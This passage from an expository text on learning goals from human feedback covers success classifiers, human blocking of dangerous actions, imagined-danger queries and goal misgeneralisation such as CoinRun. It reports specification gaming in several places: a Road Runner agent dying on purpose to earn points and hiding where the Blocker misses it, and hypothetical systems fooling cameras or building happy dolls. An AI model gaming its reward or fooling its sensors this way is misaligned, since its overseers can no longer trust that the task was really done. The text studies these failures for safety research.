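The method never asks the person about images that the classifier scores low. So if the classifier wrongly rejects cups with milk, nobody will find out, and the robot will learn to make only black coffee. The person also judges from the same image the classifier uses. If a coaster on a cup looks like coffee to both, the person's answer will confirm the mistake.

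Singh and colleagues tested the remedies separately and together on a real robot arm, with ten trials for each result:

| Task | Neither remedy | Own states as negatives | Questions to a person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The plain classifier failed every time, and neither remedy was reliable alone. Combining them makes sense because the robot's own states provide thousands of negatives without any human effort, and the person's answers add new examples of success. Ten trials per task is a small test, but simulated experiments with five training runs per method gave similar results. The combination did best or tied for best on all three simulated tasks, while each remedy alone succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

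### Classifiers for a single task

*PAKT* trains its classifier once, before the robot starts to practise, and then freezes it. This resembles the plain classifier that failed in 2019, but the data differ, mainly because the researchers deliberately recorded near-misses, such as a memory module pushed only partly into its slot, seated unevenly, or touching the wrong slot. After training, the policies succeeded in 98 to 100% of their final trials across the four tasks.

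A frozen classifier is easier to rely on here than it would be in a kitchen. The robot already holds the part at the start of each attempt, its starting position varies by only two centimetres in each direction, and the attempt lasts at most 20 seconds. Few unexpected situations can arise within those limits, so people can record most of the plausible near-misses. A person also watches the training and intervenes when the robot misbehaves. A coffee robot that roams a kitchen for an hour could reach many more states that nobody thought to record.

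Success detectors can also replace the person who scores a robot's performance. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built *AutoEval*, a system that tests robot policies day and night. For each of three scenes (a sink, a drawer and a cloth), they collected and labelled about 1,000 images, which took less than ten minutes of steering the robot by hand. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on these images. Such a model is a network already trained on large numbers of pictures and texts, and it can answer questions about an image. For the drawer scene, they asked the model whether the drawer was open.

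The researchers deployed a detector only if it was more than 95% accurate. They measured this on about 100 images held back from training, and also steered the robot through the task by hand while the detector classified every frame. If it fell short, they collected the images it had misclassified and retrained it on them. For some scenes, the detector could also output "invalid", for instance when an object had fallen out of reach, and the system could then call a person.

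The resulting scores were close to those of human evaluators. Six policies each attempted five tasks, with 50 trials per combination under each form of evaluation. The system counted 408 successes in its 1,500 trials, and human evaluators counted 379 in theirs. The counts matched for 18 of the 30 combinations. The system's count was higher for ten and lower for two, so it tended to err towards approval. The policies were not being trained on these scores. If they had been, they could have learned to seek out the situations that caused the errors.

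In one set of 50 trials, the system wrongly recorded three successes at putting a toy eggplant in a sink because the robot had failed to put the eggplant back between trials. A state classifier detects that the eggplant is in the sink, but not how it got there. A coffee robot with the same kind of reward could earn it by finding a cup that somebody else had filled.

### General vision-language models as success detectors

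A vision-language model may be able to judge success without any flagged examples. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show a model a video of a robot, followed by the statement that the robot completes a certain task. They then measure how likely the model is to continue with the word "True". The reward is the logarithm of that probability:

*r* = log *p*("True" | video, instruction).

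The wording of the question matters. The researchers also tried measuring how likely the model was to produce the instruction itself after seeing the video, but this worked less well. They suspect that if the instruction is to peel an apple, the model assigns a high probability to the word "apple" whenever an apple is in view, whether or not anybody has peeled it.

Chen and colleagues tested success detection on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts by real robots, combining the scores from two forms of the question. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the success got the higher score 93.9% of the time with a small model and 96.5% with a larger one. The figure was 93.0% for Robometer, a model trained specifically to judge robots.

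These figures show that the scores rank attempts well, but a robot also needs to know which scores are high enough to count as success. On successful attempts, log *p*("True") averaged −1.68, a probability of about 0.19. With instructions from unrelated tasks, it averaged −5.04, or about 0.006. A cut-off of 0.85 would reject even a typical success. Someone would still need flagged examples to find a suitable cut-off for each model and task.

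The researchers used the reward to decide which parts of human demonstrations a robot should copy most closely. This improved performance on all six tasks tested, and the score for picking up a cube rose from 7 to 10 out of 10. This is a fairly safe way to use an imperfect reward, because the robot copies what people did and doesn't search for new ways to increase the reward.

In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), robots learned from scratch through search, with the general model GPT-5.5 as the judge. The model was unreliable when it saw only the current image, and was right 42% of the time on the task of closing a tap. When it also received pictures of the starting state and the finished task, it was right every time.

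The position of the robot's arm also had a large effect on accuracy. When the arm was far from where it would be in an expert demonstration, GPT-5.5 recognised only 20% of successes and wrongly approved 20% of failures. When the arm was close to the expert's position, GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. The system therefore asks only about the image from each attempt that most resembles a finished task. If no image comes close, it assumes the attempt failed and doesn't ask. The pictures of the finished task used for this comparison come from a video generator adapted with three to five expert recordings.

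Robots trained this way did better than those trained with five rival reward models on all 12 simulated tasks. The judge contributed to this result. The system also gives a smaller reward for resembling the generated video, and when the researchers removed the judge and kept only that reward, a robot could get a high reward by moving its arm correctly without completing the task.

Judging an attempt by its best image could give the full reward to a robot that fills the coffee cup and then knocks it over, because one of its images shows a full cup. The method therefore suits tasks that stay done once completed, and needs a further check at the end for other tasks.

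### Learning from many kinds of failure

If classifiers go wrong because they were trained on too few kinds of failure, a much larger collection should help. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 124,354 attempts at 85 simulated tasks, of which 85,969 failed. The failures come from a trained robot policy working on its own, so they include mistakes that a person staging failures might not think of. The paper sorts them into 36 types, such as handling the wrong object, losing a grip, or letting go before anything supports the object.

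They then trained reward models on this collection and tested them on attempts held back from it. The new models scored about 98% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. Four earlier general reward models scored between 51% and 71%, and guessing would score 50%. The comparison favours the new models because the test used the same simulator and tasks as their training.

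In the example of 10,000 plans, even a classifier that approved 98% of good plans and only 2% of bad ones would approve 98 good plans and 198 bad ones, so two-thirds of the approved plans would be bad. For most of the approved plans to be good, it would have to approve fewer than 1% of the bad ones.

When the amount of data is fixed, adding variety can also make a model less accurate on individual tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 4,739 attempts drawn from either 10 or 50 tasks, and measured how far their estimates of progress were from the reference values. Training on 50 tasks reduced the average error across all 50 from 0.176 to 0.126, but raised the error on the original ten from 0.120 to 0.139. With about five times as much data, the error on those ten fell to 0.109. Someone who needs a robot for only a few tasks and has time to record only a few thousand examples may do better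 to record failures on those tasks.

The most informative experiment used the reward models to train policies on five tasks:

| Reward used in training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 38.0% |
| True outcome, from the simulator | 40.8% |
| Learned estimate of progress and success | 40.0% |
| The same, with penalties for recognised failures | 50.6% |

Training on the simulator's own verdict improved the average by less than three points. That verdict defines success in these tests, so no policy could exploit it, and wrong approvals can't have limited the improvement. A verdict alone at the end of an attempt doesn't show what went wrong, whereas a penalty for losing a grip identifies the mistake. For the coffee robot, this suggests flagging spills and dropped cups as separate kinds of failure instead of marking them all simply as undesired. The researchers tested these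 rewards only in simulation.

### Near-successes

General reward models still mistake near-successes for successes. When Liu and colleagues tried one of them, RoboReward, on a real robot arm that had to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube, it struggled to tell attempts that almost worked from those that did. People had to keep intervening during training, and the robot's success rate didn't improve reliably. With GPT-5.5 and reference pictures, success rates rose steadily and interventions fell. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that their method may give unreliable scores when a task depends on precise alignment or small objects.

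Detectors trained for a single scene do better, though not on every task. In the AutoEval tests of Zhou and colleagues, the system and human evaluators disagreed most about folding a cloth. For one policy, the system counted 12 successes in 50 trials and the human evaluators counted 3. The evaluators accepted any cloth folded at least a quarter of the way along the diagonal, so many attempts could end close to that threshold. The two counts came from separate sets of 50 trials, so chance may explain part of the gap.

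The best results come from tasks where people have recorded images of near-misses in advance, as in *PAKT*, which credits those images with reducing wrong approvals. For coffee, this would mean flagging cups that are two-thirds full, cups standing half over the counter's edge, and cups of hot water with a little coffee in them. These images wouldn't help with coffee made from yesterday's grounds if it looks the same on camera as a fresh cup.

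## Learning about dangerous states without entering them

The coffee robot would learn more from one flag on a broken vase than from another flag on a full cup, but a vase has to break before anyone can flag it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent enters dangerous states repeatedly while learning to avoid them. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated agent this way in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, and it fell off a cliff more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge.

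A person can reduce the damage by stopping the agent just before it does something dangerous. Alternatively, the agent can generate hypothetical dangerous situations and ask a person about them.

### Blocking dangerous actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human intervention on three Atari games. A person watches a slowed-down game and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would cause a catastrophe, meaning something the person considers unacceptable even during training, the person substitutes a safe action and the agent receives a penalty. The program records each situation and action, along with whether the person blocked it, and then trains a classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from training, it replaces the person and is never removed.

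Losing a life in a video game harms nobody, so the researchers chose certain events to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where it plays a bird chased by a coyote, it must not lose a life on the first level. A person watched each game for about four and a half hours, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours.

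Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also protected other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell from about one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

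Road Runner was harder partly because its catastrophes were more varied, and partly because the agent could gain by dying. Dying at the right moment sent it back to part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker presumably missed this position because it looked unlike the others, which is the same kind of error as the coaster on the coffee cup.

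Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting human mistakes in the labels of the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, so those mistakes had caused much of the failure.

Agents that were heavily penalized for each catastrophe, but not blocked from causing one, never stopped causing them. In Pong, even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a forbidden action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. The researchers attribute this to forgetting. Once an agent stops making a mistake, its recent experience no longer includes that mistake, and further training can undo what it learned. A coffee robot that keeps learning would therefore need its Blocker even after it seemed to have learned to avoid vases.

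The labour required depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous:

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, collecting the 120 examples took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. It was this quick because an untrained agent often heads for the forbidden zone. An agent that already avoided the zone would attempt to enter it about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. So the examples take longer to collect as the agent becomes safer. If a coffee robot reached for the vase once a month, a person would need ten years to block it 120 times.

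The person must also be able to act in time. In all three games, a player can avoid the catastrophe at the last moment. In his slides on the same experiments, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans gives the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road, where blocking the final action would be too late. He suggests a wide safety margin, which for the coffee robot might mean stopping the arm 20 centimetres from the vase.

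Robotics researchers still use human intervention, mostly by having an operator watch the robot, decide when to take over and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* (2026) transfers these decisions to a second agent, which learns to make them while the robot learns its task. A person can still take over as a last resort.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method in which people flag hypothetical events. The program first learns a simulator from recordings, which can come from random actions or careful people. For camera images, one network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, another predicts how an action will change those numbers, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture.

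The program then searches the simulator for behaviour worth showing to a person, who flags each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The program retrains four classifiers on all the flags so far and uses their average probabilities to calculate the reward. In one task, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe would get 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the agent would do better to stay where it was. This process repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions. An agent acts in the real environment only after that. It plans by simulating possible actions and choosing those with the highest predicted reward.

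To find a question, the program looks for the imagined sequence *τ* that maximises

*J*(*τ*) + *λ* log *p*(*τ*).

Here *J* measures how useful the person's answer might be, *p*(*τ*) is the probability of the sequence according to the simulator, and *λ* sets how much realism counts. There are four versions of *J*, and the program asks about one sequence for each in every round. The researchers tried them on a navigation task, in which a point moves around a square to reach a goal and avoid a trap, and on a car-racing game:

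| The search looks for | Purpose | Found in navigation | Found in car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the classifiers | Get answers likely to change the reward | The edges of the goal and the trap | The car slowing down at the edge of the road |
| High predicted reward | Expose states wrongly scored as good | An empty corner, then later the goal | The car following the road round a bend |
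| Low predicted reward | Collect examples of danger | The trap | The car leaving the road as fast as it can |
| Distance from earlier examples | Cover neglected situations | The corners of the square | The car standing still |

The empty corner is an example of the search correcting a mistake before the agent acts on it. The first examples showed the point moving up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model gave even higher scores to positions beyond the goal. Flagging those positions as neutral removed the error. Singh and colleagues also asked about the highest-scoring images, but only after a real robot had produced them.

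In the navigation task, the agent started in the lower left corner during training, close to the goal and far from the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right, with the trap in its way. Methods that requested feedback only on real behaviour never learned that the trap existed. Their agents never reached the goal in the test and crashed about 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The agent's success rate varied between roughly 60 and 80%, according to *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a post by Leike and Reddy (2019) on the website of the AI company DeepMind. In car racing, ReQueST's score peaked near 1,700, while the other methods stayed under 1,000.

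When the navigation agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse. Its questions helped because they covered a danger the agent hadn't encountered in practice.

These experiments were easier than training a robot in a kitchen in two ways. A program with access to the true reward supplied the flags, so nobody misjudged a scene. The navigation simulator also didn't have to depict the trap, because a state was a pair of coordinates. The researchers had set *λ* to zero, so the search could place that point anywhere. For a coffee robot, the search would have to produce a recognisable picture of a broken vase. With a low *λ* it might produce an image that nobody could interpret, and with a high *λ* it might never show a vase breaking, because no recording contains one. In the racing game, the method worked best when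 every imagined sequence was consistent with the simulator.

### A test with real people

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST in a three-dimensional world with data from people. The agent had to eat three apples on a platform with no walls, and one apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a switch. Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each, trying not to fall off, and produced about 15,000 recordings for the simulator. One contractor then spent ten hours judging 700 imagined clips by drawing a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The contractor raised the curve as the agent approached an apple and dropped it to the minimum when the agent came close to the edge.

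The resulting agent ate two apples on average. An agent taking random actions ate one and fell off in about half its attempts. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, after its 900 falls. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on platform size, and all the remaining falls were contractors' mistakes while recording. An agent trained on good, neutral and unsafe flags instead of curves did much worse, barely managing one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed an apple being eaten, so it had very few good flags to learn from.

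In a second version of the task, the distance between two blocks in the room determined the agent's reward. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and largely ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because the contractor had marked getting close to a block as bad. It still sometimes touched the blocks, especially in the smaller arenas.

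The researchers also repeated the procedure without any recording in which a contractor fell or touched a block. The agent's safety didn't change significantly, so the simulator did not need to be trained on accidents. But the recordings still showed the edge and the blocks, and people could flag the moments when the agent came too close. Some dangers have no such warning signs, and Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the grip opens. They suggest recording plastic cups being dropped and hoping that the simulator generalises to porcelain. Similarly, a coffee robot might learn to keep its arm away from the vase without any recording of one breaking, if some recordings include a vase.

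Apples flickered in and out of view in the simulator, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours, so the researchers couldn't check an agent's safety by running it through whole simulated episodes. They also chose some of the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual game. Doing the same in a kitchen would risk breaking real vases.

### Can people judge imagined scenes?

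Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, compared ReQueST with a simpler way of producing imagined danger, in which a person drives a car inside the learned simulator and deliberately leaves the road. Ten drives took five minutes in total. ReQueST's search took more than three minutes per 50-step clip, or about four hours for 75 clips. With the same kind of flags, there was weak evidence that the human drives led to somewhat higher scores, and no clear difference in how often the car went onto the grass.

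Changing the questions did reduce driving on grass. The person first says whether each of two clips is safe, and chooses between them only if both are safe. Training gives more weight to answers about safety than to other preferences. The car then drove more cautiously and somewhat more slowly.

Two people judged the same 600 pairs of clips. Both skipped 172 of them, partly because of faults in the simulated images and ambiguous behaviour. They both answered 293 pairs that showed danger, and disagreed on 6 of these, or about 2%. This suggests that people can judge danger consistently when the picture is clear, but a coffee robot may most need answers about the scenes they would skip. When the researchers deliberately reversed some of the answers about danger, the method withstood error rates of up to 10% to some extent, but broke down above 15%.

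Agreement between the two people can't reveal an error in the simulator. If the simulated vase bounces when it hits the floor, both will call the scene safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore want the recordings to include past failures or controlled accidents, and they too suggest dropping plastic cups.

### Simulators that expect success

World models have become far more realistic since 2019, but many still predict success too often. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of world models for robots, includes a recording of a robot failing to lift a milk carton. A world model given instructions that specified a failure still generated a video of a clean lift with no visible fault. Robots in training data mostly succeed, so success is the most likely continuation.

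*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found the same tendency in four published models. Its remedy is to alter the actions in successful demonstrations, run the altered versions in simulation or on a real robot, and train the model on what happens. On a real robot arm, a model trained further on successes alone made 90% of failures look like successes. Adding deliberate failures to the training reduced this to 33%. That rate could still mislead a person who relied on the model, and achieving it required someone to produce real failures.

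Some models can depict failures without being fine-tuned on them. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations still generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. The model may have learned what failures look like during earlier training.

Broad training may also help with dangers that nobody has recorded locally. Waymo (2026), the driverless-car company, reports that its simulator can show a car meeting a tornado or an elephant. The simulator builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. A coffee robot with a similar simulator could probably show its owner a smashed vase even if every vase in her kitchen was intact. It is less clear whether the simulator would correctly predict which movements smash the vase.

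*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) checked some predicted accidents against reality. The researchers edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace and used a video model to predict what the robot would do. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. The researchers then rebuilt such scenes with real props and observed the unsafe behaviours the model had predicted. This supports using simulators to find dangers, but it doesn't measure how many real accidents a simulator would miss.

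A robot can also use imagined images to detect hazards while it works. *WAtcher* (2026) trains a hazard detector that uses the imagined outcome of the robot's next movement. Adding this outcome raised balanced accuracy from 75.6% to 81.0% on one dataset and from 72.1% to 77.4% on another. On recordings from real robots, the imagined frames blurred when they predicted more than about 0.3 seconds ahead. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres in that time, which might be enough to stop before hitting a vase but not to plan a route around it.

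## Why flagged examples leave the goal open

Imagined accidents let a person flag states that nobody would want to create on purpose. But any set of flags covers only a limited number of states, and the robot has to judge the rest. Several goals may fit every flagged example equally well, which researchers call *under-specification*. This can happen because something important never varied in the examples, or because the flags describe sensor data when the person cares about the objects behind the data. A goal can also stop making sense if the robot changes how it represents the world.

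### The tank story

Writers on machine learning often illustrate missing variation with a story about tanks. In Soares's version, somebody photographed empty woods on one day and woods with hidden tanks on the next. A program learned to tell the two sets apart, even in photographs held back from training, but it failed on new pictures. The first day had been sunny and the second cloudy, and the program had learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues cite the same 1992 source, but in their version the program had to tell Soviet tanks from American ones.

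The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that differ on the decade, the army, the terrain, whether some of the tanks were plywood, and whether the program detected clouds, shadows or a fault in the film. None leads back to an original study. The essay tentatively traces the story to a talk in the early 1960s, after which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a tank-recognising network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He doesn't claim that anyone checked. Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall published work on a real tank-recognition project in 1964, but their paper doesn't mention such a failure, and an earlier study for the project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness.

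The essay also argues that this exact mistake is unlikely now. Engineers routinely train image classifiers on brightened and darkened copies of each picture, so that brightness no longer predicts the label. They also tend to start from networks already trained on a million varied photographs. But similar mistakes do happen. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that seemed very good at recognising types of bug on microscope slides. The laboratory had made the slides for each type on different days, and the classifier was distinguishing them by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

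A test on held-back examples can't expose this kind of mistake, because those examples come from the same days as the rest. A coffee classifier that is 95% accurate on held-back pictures of one kitchen may rely on something peculiar to that kitchen. Brightened copies help only because engineers already know that brightness is irrelevant, and engineers can't deliberately vary a feature they haven't thought of.

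Soares describes how this could happen with something people care about much more. Suppose a training set gives high ratings to real cases of happy people and low ratings to real cases of pointless suffering. Everything in the set that looks like a happy person is a real person, roughly two metres tall, whose happiness matters. A rule that gives high ratings to human-shaped objects proclaiming happiness fits all of this data, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to build many small mechanical dolls. Including a few dolls with low ratings would rule this out, but Soares thinks the designers could easily leave them out because the point seems too obvious. He also doesn't expect patches to be enough. If the designers insist on real humans, the system may drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it may directly stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains.

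### Counting the goals that fit

Suppose five yes-or-no features describe every possible result of the coffee task: whether the cup is full, upright, clean and clear of the counter's edge, and whether the counter is dry. They allow 2⁵ = 32 states, and a person has correctly flagged 20 of them. If a goal is a list that marks each state as desired or undesired, the flags settle 20 entries and leave 12 open. Each open entry can be desired or undesired, so 2¹² = 4,096 goals agree with every flag.

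The robot can't judge an unflagged state by counting how many of these goals list it as acceptable. Suppose nobody has flagged the state in which a full, upright, clean cup is on a dry counter but too close to the edge. Exactly half of the goals, 2,048, list it as acceptable, because each of them can be paired with a goal that differs only in that entry. If the person now flags this state, 2,048 goals remain, and each of the other 11 states is still acceptable under half of them. Without some further assumption, the robot learns nothing from a flag about any other state.

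The robot can only generalise if it prefers some rules to others before it sees any flags. Suppose it considers only rules that list required features, such as "full and upright". Each of the five features is either on the list or not, so there are 32 such rules. Flagging a perfect result as desired eliminates none of them. But flagging an otherwise perfect result with an empty cup as undesired eliminates the 16 rules that don't require a full cup. Flagging four more results as undesired, each missing a different one of the other features, leaves a single rule, which labels all 32 states. With this restriction, six flags are enough to identify the goal, whereas 20 flags left thousands of goals open without it.

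This works only if the person's goal really is a list of required features, and if the candidate features include everything that matters. Adding a sixth feature, whether everything else in the kitchen is unbroken, doubles the number of states to 64. Nothing else is broken in any of the recordings, so nobody has flagged any of the 32 states in which something is. With no preference among rules, the original 20 flags leave 44 states open, and more than 17 trillion goals fit. With rules restricted to lists of required features, the six well-chosen flags leave two possible goals. One requires only the five coffee features, and the other also requires that nothing else is broken.

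These two rules first disagree when the robot meets a vase. A robot that selects shorter rules will ignore the vase, while one that selects longer rules will go round it. But the second robot will also require everything else that happened to stay the same in the recordings, and may avoid using the blue mug because every recorded cup was white. The flags give no reason to choose either preference, so the robot's designer has to choose one or accept whichever the learning program happens to have.

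### The coin at the end of the level

The best-documented experiments on missing variation use the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. It received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. Training lasted 200 million steps and used 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

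The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. They distinguish it from a loss of ability, where the agent gets stuck or dies. An agent that keeps its abilities can do more damage, because it can use them to reach the worst states its mistaken goal allows.

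Unlike the imaginary tank program, this agent was always rewarded for exactly what the researchers intended, which was getting the coin. But a policy doesn't contain the reward that trained it, and may come to pursue anything that accompanied high reward in training. The coffee robot's goal is therefore under-specified twice, first when a program turns flags into a classifier and again when it turns the classifier's scores into a policy. A classifier that scores broken vases correctly won't help if the robot never encountered a vase in training and no longer uses the classifier when it does encounter one.

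The researchers also found that two parts of the same agent had learned different goals. Besides its policy, the agent had a network that predicted future reward. On 950 images, this network predicted high reward at the end of the level, with no discernible difference between images with and without a visible coin. The researchers then altered the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The agent walked through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the network's prediction was highest just before it. Apparently, the policy had learned to go right, and the network had learned to predict reward for reaching the wall. In training, either goal would get the agent to the coin.

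An agent can often succeed while pursuing the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in the way. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters rather than from any pursuit of coins. The researchers, two of whom were at the company Aligned AI, also tested a proprietary method for finding goals that fit the training data. It found two, and after a person chose between them by comparing two pictures, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels.

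When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the resulting agent handled coins anywhere in the level. So the examples don't have to cover every case, as long as they distinguish the intended goal from other goals the agent might learn.

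This was harder in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, where a simulated mouse had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always worked. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

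### When the telling examples are rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few good examples may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose total reward in any situation lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction *α* of training situations distinguish the intended goal from a rival goal. An agent that pursues the rival goal loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most *α*. Training never finds a perfect policy, and might stop anywhere within some margin *ε* of the best possible average reward. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, the agent can finish training with the wrong goal.

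For example, suppose vases appear in 1% of practice runs. A robot that breaks every one of them loses at most 0.01 of its average reward. A robot trained to within 0.02 of the best average may therefore still break vases, and in a house full of vases it would break them constantly.

Their remedy is to choose practice situations by the agent's *regret*, which is the best reward it could have earned in a situation minus what it did earn. A program finds situations with high regret and makes the agent practise them. If the robot breaks vases, the program will soon give it mostly situations that contain vases. The method is called minimax regret because it aims to make the largest regret as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst regret over all available situations is at most *ε*, its average reward in use is within *ε* of the best possible, whatever mixture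 of those situations it meets.

They tested this in three kinds of maze, varying the share of levels that separated the two goals from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, agents learned the intended goal only when such levels made up about 10% of the total in two kinds of maze, and about 1% in the third. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the maze where the cheese was usually in a corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with fewer such levels.

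Regret is hard to measure, however, because measuring it requires the best achievable reward. In one maze with keys and chests, where the agent earned reward only by opening chests, one method misjudged the best achievable reward by estimating it from the agent's past results, and it did worse than ordinary training. The most reliable method worked at every share of separating levels above zero, but it relied on a separate program that solved each maze exactly. With no separating levels, the methods failed unless they could create some by editing other levels.

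The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare situations, which is a serious limitation for a robot that learns from flags. If nobody has flagged a broken vase, the classifier may give a full cup beside a smashed vase the same 0.97 as any other full cup. The robot then appears to have no regret, so the program has no basis for making it practise with vases. Minimax regret therefore needs at least a few relevant flags, though it can make good use of those.

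### Which goal the agent adopts

When several goals fit, the agent's choice among them isn't random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again with a different object. Finally, they tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

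Training did not specify how an agent should choose between two such objects, but the agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things. But an agent trained on a red diamond did the reverse, so the result depended on how striking the shape was. Colour also mattered more in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, whose agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When offered a red line or a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 attempts. We therefore can't rely on a general law about shape and colour to predict whether a robot trained on white cups will prefer a blue cup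 or a white bowl.

Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after the second period of training, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new features. So a robot trained to fetch white cups, and later white bowls, might pay too little attention to the shape of the bowl.

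In Brown and Young's simple model of these effects, training on one object raises the value of every other object in proportion to how similar the two are to the network. Their fitted similarity figures imply that, if all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring about 25%. With 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects present, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that used only the last period of training did so in 77.3%.

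The full model predicted agents left out of the fitting almost as well. This suggests developers may one day forecast which of the goals consistent with the examples an agent will adopt, so they would know where to add examples. For now the evidence comes from small mazes and one type of network, with one training run per agent.

### Real sandwiches and fake ones

More varied examples can't help when two world states look the same to the robot. If a real sandwich and a fake one produce the same observation, the state classifier gives them the same score, so no set of flags can make it accept only the real one.

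This difficulty arises in Taylor and colleagues' example of a system that has to put food in a room. People train it by placing objects on a scale in front of a camera and labelling the readings, or by pressing a button whenever there is food in the room. The printed picture and the rock that fool the camera and the scale might also fool the person with the button. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, makes the same point with a strawberry. Someone who shows an AI a strawberry through a webcam wants it to learn that the goal is the strawberry that caused the pixels. The AI may instead learn that the goal is the pixels, and hold a picture up to the webcam.

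Extra sensors make cheating harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this would stop a highly capable system. They would prefer the system to give a low value to any plan for fooling all its sensors, even one it could carry out. They therefore sketch a goal that depends on the system's own estimate of the state of the world.

First, a person puts a real sandwich in the room while the system watches. The system notes what state it believes the world is in, and this becomes the goal state *G*. Next, a learned function *φ* summarises any state as a short list of numbers. The value of a state *s*, which they call its utility, depends on how far its summary is from that of the goal state:

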